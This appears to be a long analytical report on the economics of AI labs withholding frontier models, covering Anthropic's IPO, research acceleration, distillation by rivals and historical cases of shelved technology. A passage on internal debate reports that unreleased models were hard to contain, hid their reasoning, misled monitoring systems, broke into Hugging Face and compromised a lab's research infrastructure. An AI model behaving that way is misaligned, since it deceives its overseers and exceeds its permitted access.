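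Shareholders who disagree with a decision to withhold a model cannot easily overturn it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public-benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. In June PitchBook scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but expected the prospectus to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. These voting arrangements protect management from dismissal but don't protect the price at which the company can sell its next shares.

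### How fixed commitments and quarterly results add pressure

Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure by the final prospectus, according to EconoTimes. Tully and Mowshowitz had made lower estimates from the first version. The $900.9 billion is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can pay only if it grows very fast or raises much more money, and either way it needs investors to believe in that growth.

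Fixed costs also make profits very sensitive to sales. In the second quarter, Anthropic would have made no operating profit if its revenue had been 8.4% lower and its costs the same. In the third quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million, but would have broken even with 3.3% more revenue at the same costs. Withholding or releasing one model could easily change revenue by that much, and so determine whether the company reports a profit or a loss.

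While Anthropic was private, it could choose when to publish its figures. In the spring of 2026 it announced its run-rate revenue when it had good news, and outsiders saw the accounts for those months only in October. As a listed company it must publish results every quarter. A two-month delay in releasing a model can fall within a single quarter, and the accounts for that quarter then reflect the lost sales but not the attacks that the delay prevented.

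Managers respond to this kind of pressure. In a survey of more than 400 financial executives published in 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal found that most would avoid starting a profitable project if it meant missing that quarter's earnings forecast. Shareholders cannot remove Anthropic's founders as easily as they could those executives. But Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and a lower share price would make it harder to hire and keep them.

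One weak quarter can also sharply lower what investors think a lab is worth. In August, six of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times that its growth could justify a valuation more than double the $965 billion it had reached in May, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Touts 14-Fold Jump in Revenue for Would-Be Investors*. By late October, after Anthropic had shown them its third-quarter revenue, some investors were discussing $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, Parekh reported. The valuation under discussion had fallen by more than $230 billion, although the quarter's sales were only about $2.3 billion below their early-summer trend. Investors were evidently lowering their forecasts for many years ahead, though cheaper Chinese models and falling AI prices probably also influenced them.

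The revenue figure accounted for only part of this. Prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% when it came out. Mowshowitz thinks the fall was small because people already knew that the company's models had been doing badly against its rivals'. If so, investors had lowered their valuations in response to model quality before the figure came out. That is some evidence that visible leadership matters, and it comes from a quarter in which Anthropic was withholding very little.

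### The share sale

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, above the range it had proposed. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, put the valuation at the low end of October's estimates. The company sold 956 million shares and existing shareholders sold another 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic announced that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy 147 million more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. About $91.6 billion of that went to the company before fees. Anthropic also sold shares in a private placement at the same time as the IPO.

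Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed 17% above it, at just over $97, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gave a lower valuation at the close than Dina had given at the offer price. The two probably counted different numbers of shares, since some counts include shares that staff and lenders have yet to receive. On Dina's count, the closing price implied a valuation of about $1.75 trillion.

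A first-day rise of 17% means Anthropic could have sold the same shares for about $16 billion more. This is the same kind of loss as *K*, but it is an ordinary one. Since 1980, newly listed American companies have risen by an average of nearly 20% on their first day, according to Ritter's data. There is no sign in the sale that buyers demanded an unusually low price from a lab that sometimes withholds models.

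It also cannot rule out a lasting discount, because the market price would include one too. The best comparison would be a similar lab whose legal form includes no duty to the public. OpenAI is a weaker comparison than it looks, because it also became a public benefit corporation in 2025, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Parekh reported that OpenAI had filed its own confidential draft by June and that investors now expect it to list in 2027. Until it publishes a prospectus, outsiders cannot see what it tells investors about its dependence on new releases or its freedom to delay them.

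## What a lab gains from a model it does not sell

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had models far stronger than any they sold. Such a lab can use the model for its own research, sell what the model produces, keep its answers away from rivals, or hold it in reserve until a competitor catches up. *D* and *V*, the copying and internal-use terms in the first section, include only the gains the lab would lose by selling the model.

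### Faster research

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its researchers' AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June the agents had run for fewer hours than the humans worked. According to a November follow-up, summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the hard coding tasks in inference, the work of running a finished model.

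Research can speed up much less than these figures suggest. OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind them because the tasks that agents do badly take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Its agents did very little high-level planning.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report from Google DeepMind, found a much smaller effect. AI had automated some parts of AI research, but the report found no significant end-to-end acceleration. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI helping to improve itself had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).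 The October finding probably deserves more weight, since it came from a formal assessment and the later remark came from an executive discussing his own products. However, a lab also has a reason to report a low figure, because rapid acceleration could bring extra obligations under its own safety policy.

After an 11-week study at Anthropic, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the speed-up is clear only when Anthropic's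 unreleased models are counted, so anyone who looked only at products on sale could miss it.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger rise in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates the size of that rise in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total (exactly three if each normally supplies half the growth). Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and chips for experiments matter equally in improving algorithms, so the rate of progress rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, she gets a range of four to nine times, and perhaps ten once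 she accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about twelve times, although people are poor judges of their own productivity.

#### How much of this depends on withholding

In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. That is a very high value for internal use, but OpenAI's staff would have the agents whether or not the company sold them.

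Withholding the model also gives the lab a head start over rivals who would otherwise have rented it. Suppose the model lets the lab do research at 1.9 times the old pace, and rivals who could rent it would keep up. If rivals without it still worked at the old pace, two months of exclusive use would put the lab 1.8 months further ahead. If they already worked at 1.6 times the old pace with their own models, they could close the gap in about 11 days.

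The example in the section on lost revenue gives a rough value for a longer lead. In it, a lab earned $300 million from a six-month lead and lost $167 million by waiting two months. If the premium that customers pay grows in step with the lead, an extra 1.8 months would add about $207 million to what the next model earns, more than the delay cost. An extra 11 days would add only about $39 million, so the lab would have to keep its advantage through four or five more models to recover the loss. Withholding a model for research is therefore most profitable when rivals have no good research model of their own, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now have them.

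The lab can also quickly reassign the chips that would have served customers. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because early evidence suggested dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

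Researchers' agents do not yet need many of those chips. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. If 2,000 researchers averaged $5,000, they would use $10 million a day, about a tenth of what OpenAI was selling in late August. That could change fast, because the median had roughly quadrupled from just over $600 in mid-August, and two more quadruplings would take internal use above sales.

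### Selling the results

A lab can withhold a model and still sell the discoveries it makes with it, but so far the most famous results have earned prestige more than money. Two of them can be read for free. OpenAI published a large set of mathematical proofs by an internal model on 6 October, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

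The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why knowledge is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge what a discovery is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Patents solve the problem for some discoveries, such as drugs, but nobody can patent a theorem.

Drug discovery offers a working example. Isomorphic Labs, which shares a parent company with Google, uses its own AI to design drugs for pharmaceutical firms. In January 2024 it signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid $82.5 million up front and could pay nearly $3 billion more if the drugs succeed. The upfront sum is less than Anthropic's revenue for half a day in the third quarter. Most of the rest depends on clinical trials that take years, too long for a lab that needs money to train its next model.

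Security work brings in revenue sooner. A software company that hires a lab to find flaws gets a list it can use immediately, and that list gives rivals almost nothing to train on. But many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were in free software whose maintainers could never have paid for the search, and Anthropic subsidised the work.

Selling results also makes the lab responsible for checking them. The day after OpenAI released its proofs, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. When a lab sells access, customers who know their own fields do most of the checking. A lab selling finished work in law or medicine would have to hire experts to check it, and would compete with firms that now buy its API.

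### Keeping outputs from rivals

Anthropic's February disclosure is the most detailed public account of how much rivals copy. It traced 16 million exchanges to three Chinese labs: about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was distilling its models. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing so on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

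People close to the dispute disagree about how much the copying helped. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. These are opinions from interested parties, and measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

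The copiers paid very little. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens at Opus's June price of $25 per million, they would have paid about $800,000 in total.

But blocking copiers does not by itself make withholding profitable. Even if rivals could not start copying until the release, a two-month delay would still cost the lab in the six-month example $33 million. The lab profits from withholding only if it earns something from the model while keeping it private, or if copies of the new model would have undercut products it already sells. It could earn money from the private model by selling smaller models trained on it, although rivals could then distil those.

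Labs can also block copiers without withholding anything from other customers, as Anthropic tries to do with Fable 5's filters. Withholding a model adds protection only against copiers who would get past these defences.

Anthropic guards its research methods as well as its models' answers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this would avoid giving other developers information that could accelerate them. It could have kept those methods secret even if it sold every model.

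### A stronger model in reserve

An unreleased model might also discourage competitors from entering the market. For example, a start-up might have to spend $10 billion to build the best model on sale, and expect to earn $2 billion a month for the six months until someone overtakes it, for a profit of $2 billion. But if an established lab has a better model ready and releases it a month later, the start-up earns only $2 billion and loses $8 billion. On these numbers, a 20% chance that such a model exists reduces the start-up's expected profit to zero, which is enough to make the investment unattractive.

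The threat works only if the start-up believes that the model exists and that the lab would release it. The lab can show that the model exists by publishing proofs and benchmark scores. Convincing the start-up that it would release the model is harder if the lab has called it too dangerous to sell, because releasing it to beat a competitor would show that the warning was insincere or that the lab was willing to ignore it. A lab that withheld a model because it was too expensive to run can make the threat more easily, since it can accept a lower margin for a while.

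A withheld model also becomes outdated. Google arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months, so a lab would have to keep replacing its withheld model to stay ahead of newcomers. Some newcomers don't need to make money from the model itself. Meta can fund its models from advertising, and several Chinese labs give their weights away.

Anthropic released Opus 5 just after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Anthropic may have been holding Opus 5 in reserve, but the timing would have looked the same if it had already planned to launch that week. If labs do hold models in reserve, this has not stopped Moonshot and others from building rivals.

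### What AI researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026), and asked them whether labs would sell models that could do AI research. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four had left frontier labs, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

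Half of those who took a clear position expected labs to keep such models internal, and 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced models for their own use. The table shows how many interviews included each argument.

| Why labs would keep the models | Interviews | Why labs would release them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would use them to catch up | 12 | Labs need revenue and investors | 10 |
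| Chips are scarce | 10 | Governments would intervene | 7 |
| Others might copy or misuse them | 6 | Some companies value openness or depend on API sales | 6 |
| | | Outside customers can find more valuable uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets leak anyway | 3 |

The argument about chips depends on how valuable they are for research. One former frontier-lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. By comparison, Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If the ten-to-one ratio held, a lab should serve customers only with chips its researchers can't use well. But the estimate is for the most useful tasks, and the ratio would fall as agents moved on to less useful ones. Avoided salaries also don't provide cash to pay chip suppliers.

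A start-up founder argued for release, saying that "holding a model back is expensive" and that labs that need to raise another $20 billion every year have to show investors growing revenue. Anthropic has since raised several times that amount in a year, which strengthens the argument.

A researcher at a frontier lab predicted that if a company hoarded such a model, "the US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them". In 2026 the government instead intervened to limit access to models, asking OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 and forcing Anthropic to switch off Fable 5.

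The counts are a rough guide at best. The 182 people invited were not a random sample, and one author alone sorted the arguments into categories. The number of people who raise an argument is also weak evidence of its strength. The interviews are still useful because they took place before Mythos, when nobody was defending a particular decision.

### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By November 2026, staff at the two labs were debating the same choice on safety grounds. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be made safe to sell. Some of these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the systems monitoring them.

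Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies. One version of that plan would give outsiders access through narrower products in areas such as science, mathematics or business software. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that the company may hold back even when that is costly.

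Events at OpenAI support Anthropic's point. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in in July, according to Mills. That month OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Internal-only use keeps a model away from criminals but does not prevent harm that the model causes by itself, so the harm avoided, *H*, is smaller than if the lab stopped running the model. A lab that withholds a model to use it more heavily on research may even increase the risk of such harm.

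Selling narrower products would let a lab keep more of the revenue, but this removes some dangers more easily than others. A lab can sell a chemistry tool that cannot write software attacks. Removing the hacking ability from a general programming agent is much harder, because programming and hacking rely on the same skills. The labs also earn a great deal of their money from programming.

A lab that stopped training would save the cost of its next model, but its income would not last long as prices fell and competitors kept training.

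### When internal use could replace sales

Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $17.5 billion. Its cash at the end of June and the proceeds of its share sale total roughly $223 billion, enough to cover three years of spending at that rate with no revenue. Not serving customers would save money, but Anthropic has also committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, and each new model has tended to cost more than the last. Investors would have to provide the remaining money without seeing any sales.

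A company with another source of income could withhold a model for longer. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought that labs inside large technology companies had more freedom to keep models internal. Google, which earns money from advertising, is one example. But Google also sells its models to cloud customers, and a rival's chatbot could threaten its search business, so it has reasons to release them.

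For a lab without such a parent, research results would have to bring in tens of billions of dollars a year, and the Isomorphic agreements bring in far less. Faster research could justify the expense only if investors believed it would soon lead to something much more valuable than today's products. Investors would more easily keep believing this if rivals had no comparable research models, but all three leading labs now have them.

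A lab can more easily keep its best model for itself and rely on revenue from a weaker one, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026, while customers still choose the weaker model at its price.

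## Firms that shelved better technology, and what their rivals did

Established firms in other industries have also kept selling an older product after their own engineers had built or patented a better one. Some did so for decades without harm, while others lost customers within months. Economists have worked out when it is more profitable to shelve the better product, and historians have studied what happened to firms that tried.

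### When shelving pays

In his 1962 paper on why knowledge is hard to sell, Kenneth Arrow also asked who gains most from an invention. A monopolist already profits from its old technology, so if it launches something better, the new profit replaces the old one and the firm gains only the difference. A newcomer has no existing profit to replace, so it gains the whole amount. Jean Tirole named this the "replacement effect", according to *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation.

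Suppose a firm's old product earns 100. The new one would earn 130, but launching it costs 50, which leaves 80. With no competitor, the firm earns more by keeping the old product. A newcomer would launch the same new product if it expected to earn more than 50 from it.

A rival changes the sum. Suppose the old product would earn only 40 if the rival launched first, and the chance of that is *p*. Shelving then earns 100 − 60*p* on average. Launching earns 80, provided that being first keeps the rival out. Shelving is therefore the better choice only while the chance of a rival launch is below one third. In general, it pays while

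*p* < (*A* + *F* − *N*) / (*A* − *B*)

where *A* is what the old product earns alone, *B* is what it earns against a rival's new one, *N* is what the new product would earn and *F* is the cost of launching it.

In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery showed why an incumbent might outbid a newcomer for a patent and then leave it unused. Suppose both want the patent on the new product, and it goes to the higher bidder. The newcomer expects to earn 70 in competition with the old product, or 20 after the launch cost, so it will pay at most 20. The incumbent earns 100 if nobody launches and 40 if the newcomer does, so it will pay up to 60. It wins the patent but doesn't launch, because launching would reduce its earnings to 80. Economists call this kind of early move pre-emption, and it can also lead a firm to launch first.

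Gilbert acknowledges that the result rests on strong assumptions. The firm that spends most must be nearly certain to win, and the patent must block every other route into the market. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, added that Gilbert and Newbery had ruled out selling the patent. If firms can trade patents, a newcomer that is better at research wins the race. In the example, it could then sell the patent to the incumbent for between 20 and 60, and the incumbent could still shelve it.

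Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the newcomer regains the advantage when the outcome of research is uncertain and the new product would make the old one worthless. An incumbent that might keep its old profit for years has less reason to hurry than a rival with no profit to lose.

### AT&T, General Electric and the power to wait

By 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had built a telephone answering machine that used magnetic recording. It worked inside the company and in small field tests, but AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, decided not to sell it. The historian Mark Clark reconstructed the decision from company papers in 1993. *Better, Faster, Cheaper*, a 2004 law review article on more than forty cases of suppressed technology, summarises his account.

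AT&T's managers feared that people would use the telephone less if the other party might be recording. Memos predicted that businessmen would stop negotiating by telephone and callers would stop discussing anything illegal or immoral. The company also wanted to control every device on its lines and worried that entering new markets would attract antitrust lawyers. Managers thought the answering machine would reduce the profit from calls, so the replacement effect applied even though the machine would not have replaced the telephone.

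Other companies brought magnetic recording to the American public. During the Second World War the government paid the Armour Research Foundation and the Brush Development Company to make recorders for the armed forces, and a consumer market followed. Magnetic answering machines went on sale in the United States in 1953, 19 years after Hickman's prototype. AT&T's share of telephone service did not fall, because its customers had no other provider to switch to. AT&T could also forbid them to attach most equipment from other companies to its lines until federal regulators ruled against it in 1968.

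AT&T delayed one use of magnetic recording in one country. The Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen had demonstrated the technology around 1900, and German firms were making tape recorders by the mid-1930s. Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* gives the popular account, in which AT&T conceals the invention until the 1990s, but it was Hickman's laboratory notebook that stayed hidden that long, until Clark found it in the archives.

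AT&T also limited competition by agreeing in 1926 to leave radio broadcasting, phonographs and films to other firms. In return, it received exclusive licences to the two-way wireless telephone patents of General Electric, Westinghouse and the radio company RCA. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* attributes a delay of more than four decades in wireless telephony to AT&T's control of patents, though its account of the company's motives is only a suspicion. By controlling the main patents, AT&T had made *p* very small.

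General Electric and Westinghouse held back fluorescent lighting so they could first sell as many ordinary bulbs as possible, even though the basic technology was widely known in the 1920s. Electricity companies encouraged the delay because they feared that efficient lamps would reduce demand for power. The two manufacturers brought out fluorescent lamps in 1938, when a smaller firm, Sylvania, entered the market and threatened to lead it. Some of the delay was ordinary development, since engineers still had practical problems to solve in the 1930s.

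### Gillette and the stainless blade

Gillette's case is the closest to the worked example. In 1961 it had about 70% of the American razor-blade market, thanks in part to its new carbon-steel Super Blue blade, according to a collector's *Gillette company timeline*. That year Wilkinson Sword, a small British maker of swords and garden tools, began selling a stainless-steel blade that stayed sharp.

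Time's *Beastly Blades* reported that men who got three shaves from the best existing blade got more than ten from Wilkinson's stainless one. A daily shaver would therefore need about 37 blades a year instead of about 120. Gillette would earn less from every customer who switched to stainless unless it made more than three times as much profit on each blade. When its chairman, Carl Gilbert, announced that Gillette would sell a stainless blade too, he expected little benefit to earnings and spoke instead of "increased customer satisfaction".

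Wilkinson's blades relied on a 1959 Gillette patent that Gillette had not used, and Wilkinson paid it royalties, according to Time's *The Blade Battle*. Gillette had also sold a stainless blade from 1928 to 1932, so it knew of the technology, although the story is often told as a failure to see it coming. In 1961 Gillette could reasonably have put the chance of a serious challenge from a sword maker such as Wilkinson below one third.

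Wilkinson entered the American market in June 1962. Two American firms, Schick and American Safety Razor, soon copied its stainless blade, and Gillette followed in September 1963, 15 months after Wilkinson. Business histories usually put Gillette's share of double-edge blades at about 90% before Wilkinson came, and by 1964 it had fallen to 70%. (The 70% figure for 1961 covers all blades, so it is not comparable with the 1964 figure.) Gillette's profit fell from a record $45.3 million in 1962 to about $37 million in 1964. Time blamed heavy advertising and the loss of carbon-blade sales to Gillette's own stainless blades.

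Wilkinson did not press its advantage. It was slow to increase production, and in the United States it supplied hardware dealers instead of drugstores, and the dealers used the scarce blades to attract buyers for garden tools. It took 30% of the British market, according to Time's *Goliath Has the Upper Sword*. But Gillette had about 500,000 American retail outlets, and in 1964 it sold more stainless blades than all its rivals combined. Gillette lost about 20 points of market share and a fifth of its profit but remained the leader.

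Gillette's share of shaving in Europe fell from 40% in 1957 to 30% in 1964, while electric shavers' share rose from 23% to almost 40%. Wilkinson was not the main cause of Gillette's decline there.

### Xerox's Alto and Kodak's digital camera

The two best-known stories of shelved technology fit the theory less well. In 1973 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse, a graphical screen and a network connection. Xerox built about 2,000 and used most of them itself, but never put the Alto on general sale. In 1979 it showed Apple's engineers the centre's work, in a deal that let Xerox buy Apple shares before they were publicly traded. Apple launched the Lisa in 1983 and the much cheaper Macintosh in 1984.

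In *Fumbling the Future* (1988), Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander blamed Xerox managers who understood copiers and little else. Michael Hiltzik was more sympathetic to them in *Dealers of Lightning* (1999). An Alto cost more than $10,000 to build, when few offices would have spent that much on equipment for one worker. Xerox did launch a successor, the Star, in 1981, two years before Apple's Lisa. It cost $16,595, an office needed several plus a printer and a server, and it sold poorly. Xerox began with no share of the personal computer market and never gained one.

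Xerox was much quicker to sell another of the centre's inventions, the laser printer. It went on sale in 1977 and earned far more than the centre cost to run. Laser printers use paper and toner, as copiers do, so they added to Xerox's copier business. Xerox's greater speed with the printer is some evidence for the replacement effect, although the printer was also much closer to being ready for sale.

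Kodak engineer Steve Sasson built a digital camera in 1975 that took 23 seconds to record a 10,000-pixel black-and-white picture on a cassette tape. Sasson later wrote that his team saw it as "a distant possibility", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kodak's digital dilemma* (2012). The camera was a prototype that nobody would have bought, so Kodak was not withholding a finished product in 1975.

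Kodak's senior managers tracked how fast digital photography was replacing film but avoided discussing it in public for fear of speeding up film's decline, according to *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (Shih, 2016). From the mid-1990s to 2003, a separate division built a leading position in digital cameras, until phones with cameras wiped out that market too. Shih rejects the usual explanation that Kodak went bankrupt in 2012 because it ignored digital photography to protect film.

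Film was very hard to copy. Machines coated plastic with up to 24 chemical layers at 300 feet a minute, in the dark, and only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete with Kodak. A good engineer could assemble a digital camera from parts on the open market, so profit margins were thin whoever went first. In the terms of the example, *N* was far below *A*, and launching early would have replaced a very profitable product with a barely profitable one. Shih estimates that leaving film early would have cost Kodak billions of dollars in profit.

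Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business, so he has a reputation to defend, and he joined only in 1997. *Missed Moments* (2019), a master's thesis in history, argues that Kodak did miss its chance to develop the digital camera. The two accounts could both be right if Kodak was too slow before the mid-1990s and competent afterwards. Dycam, a small American firm, began selling consumers a digital camera in 1990. Kodak sold an expensive professional model from 1991 and built the consumer camera that Apple launched in 1994, so it was only a few years behind.

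### Evidence from whole industries

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured the replacement effect among makers of hard-disk drives from 1981 to 1998, when desktop computers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He used trade reports that covered nearly every manufacturer in the world each year, including those that failed. In a 2013 working paper of the same title, he reported that across several generations of drives, only about half of established firms ever made the next generation, and those that did started about two years later than newcomers.

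Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between old and new drives, and used that to estimate how much profit a firm would make with any number of competitors. He then found the launch costs that best explained when each firm launched or left. This let him simulate the industry with one motive missing. To remove the replacement effect, he split each established firm into two independent ones, one selling old drives and the other free to launch new ones.

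The replacement effect explained at least 57% of the gap between established firms and newcomers. That share was 51% in the working paper, where the gap would have been 59% wider if firms had ignored the chance to pre-empt their rivals. Established firms were slow to launch even though launching cost them less than half what it cost newcomers, whose costs included setting up in the business. In the model, an established firm's chance of launching in a given year rose to 37% by 1988 and then dropped to about 1%, because by then a dozen firms were selling the new drives and one more would have earned too little.

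These percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how firms forecast and compete. The study also measures late launches, and some of the slow firms may not have had a finished drive to withhold.

Surveys of inventors give a rough idea of how often firms leave inventions unused. Paola Giuri, Myriam Mariani and colleagues (2007) surveyed the inventors of about 9,000 European patents. The inventors reported that about 36% of the patents were unused, with roughly half of those held to block competitors and the rest simply idle. Most of the unused patents probably didn't cover better products that were ready to launch, since a patent can cover a small part of a machine or an idea that didn't work. Inventors may also not know the owner's reasons for leaving a patent unused.

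A firm can shelve a rival's technology as well as its own. In the 1930s Standard Oil sold Paraflow, an additive that kept oil flowing in the cold. When a cheaper and more effective competitor, Santopour, appeared, Standard agreed to acquire the patent rights. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* quotes an internal memo recommending that the company "retire Santopour as quickly and as quietly as possible", which it did.

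*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examines whether drug companies buy other companies to end competing projects. It followed more than 16,000 drug projects and found that an acquired project was about 23% less likely to continue if the buyer already had a similar drug, meaning one that treated the same condition in the same way. The difference was larger where the buyer faced little competition or the patent on its own drug had many years left. The paper estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were made to end a competing project.

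The researchers found little evidence that buyers dropped overlapping projects for innocent reasons, such as moving the scientists to better work. The deals also clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the competition authorities.

### The cases nobody remembers

The famous cases are a biased sample, as the famous AI cases are, because people tend to remember shelved technology when a rival launches it. The stainless blade is well known because Wilkinson launched one. The *Gillette company timeline* includes a case that few people have heard of, probably because no rival forced Gillette to act. Gillette tested a new razor, later called the Atra, in Australia in 1967, brought it to the United States, and shelved it in 1971 in favour of the Trac II. It relaunched the Atra in 1977.

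*Better, Faster, Cheaper* draws many of its cases from collections of lawsuits, which have a similar bias because they include only suppression that somebody noticed and sued over. The most successful suppression may leave no trace. Historians also seldom write about firms that shelved ideas that would have failed anyway.

Counting only the firms that waited and lost overstates the penalty for waiting, because some firms that moved first also lost. Monsanto was the first to sell a detergent for automatic washing machines, but it left the market rather than match the soap companies' advertising budgets, according to Time. Du Pont's newer fibre, Dacron, competed with its own nylon and rayon, and the company decided to stop making rayon.

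Igami's data and the drug study avoid much of this bias because they include firms and projects regardless of outcome, although Igami chose an industry known for displacing its leaders. They suggest that shelving is common and often profitable for the firm, and that in drugs a rival often never appears. A competing drug needs years of trials and may need a patent that the first firm owns.

### What carries over to AI labs

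The replacement effect gives a lab little reason to withhold a finished model, because the launch cost *F* is small once the lab has paid for training. In the example, a firm gains nothing by shelving the new product if launching it costs 30 or less, because the new product's 130 minus the launch cost is at least the old product's 100. A lab can also sell both models at different prices, as Anthropic does with Opus and Fable. Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey showed in 1998 that an incumbent may gain more from a new product than a newcomer would if it can sell the new product to customers who will pay more and the old one to those who won't. Possible exceptions are Google, whose LaMDA chatbot threatened its search business, and a lab so short of chips that the new model earns less per chip than the old one.

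General Electric and Gillette held back better technology only because waiting was profitable, so they launched when a rival made it unprofitable. AI labs have mostly cited danger as their reason for withholding models. A lab that fears misuse also loses money when a rival launches, but it may still think the loss worthwhile.

Facial recognition is a closer parallel than any of the industrial cases. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that Google had built an application that could identify strangers from photographs but withheld it because people might misuse it. In January 2020 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that Clearview AI, a little-known start-up, was selling such a service to more than 600 law enforcement agencies. Clearview had copied about three billion pictures from the web. Google's restraint may have delayed the technology's use by several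 years, but it did not keep it from the police.

Labs have much less time than the older firms had. The table gives the time between each firm having the technology, or at least the patent or the basic knowledge, and someone else selling it.

| Firm | Technology | Firm had it by | Someone else sold it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | fluorescent lamp | 1920s | 1938 (Sylvania) | about 10 years or more |
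| AT&T | magnetic answering machine | 1934 | 1953 | 19 years |
| Gillette | stainless blade | 1959 | 1961 (Wilkinson) | 2 years |
| Xerox | graphical personal computer | 1973 | 1983 (Apple) | 10 years |
| Kodak | digital camera | 1975 | 1990 (Dycam) | 15 years |

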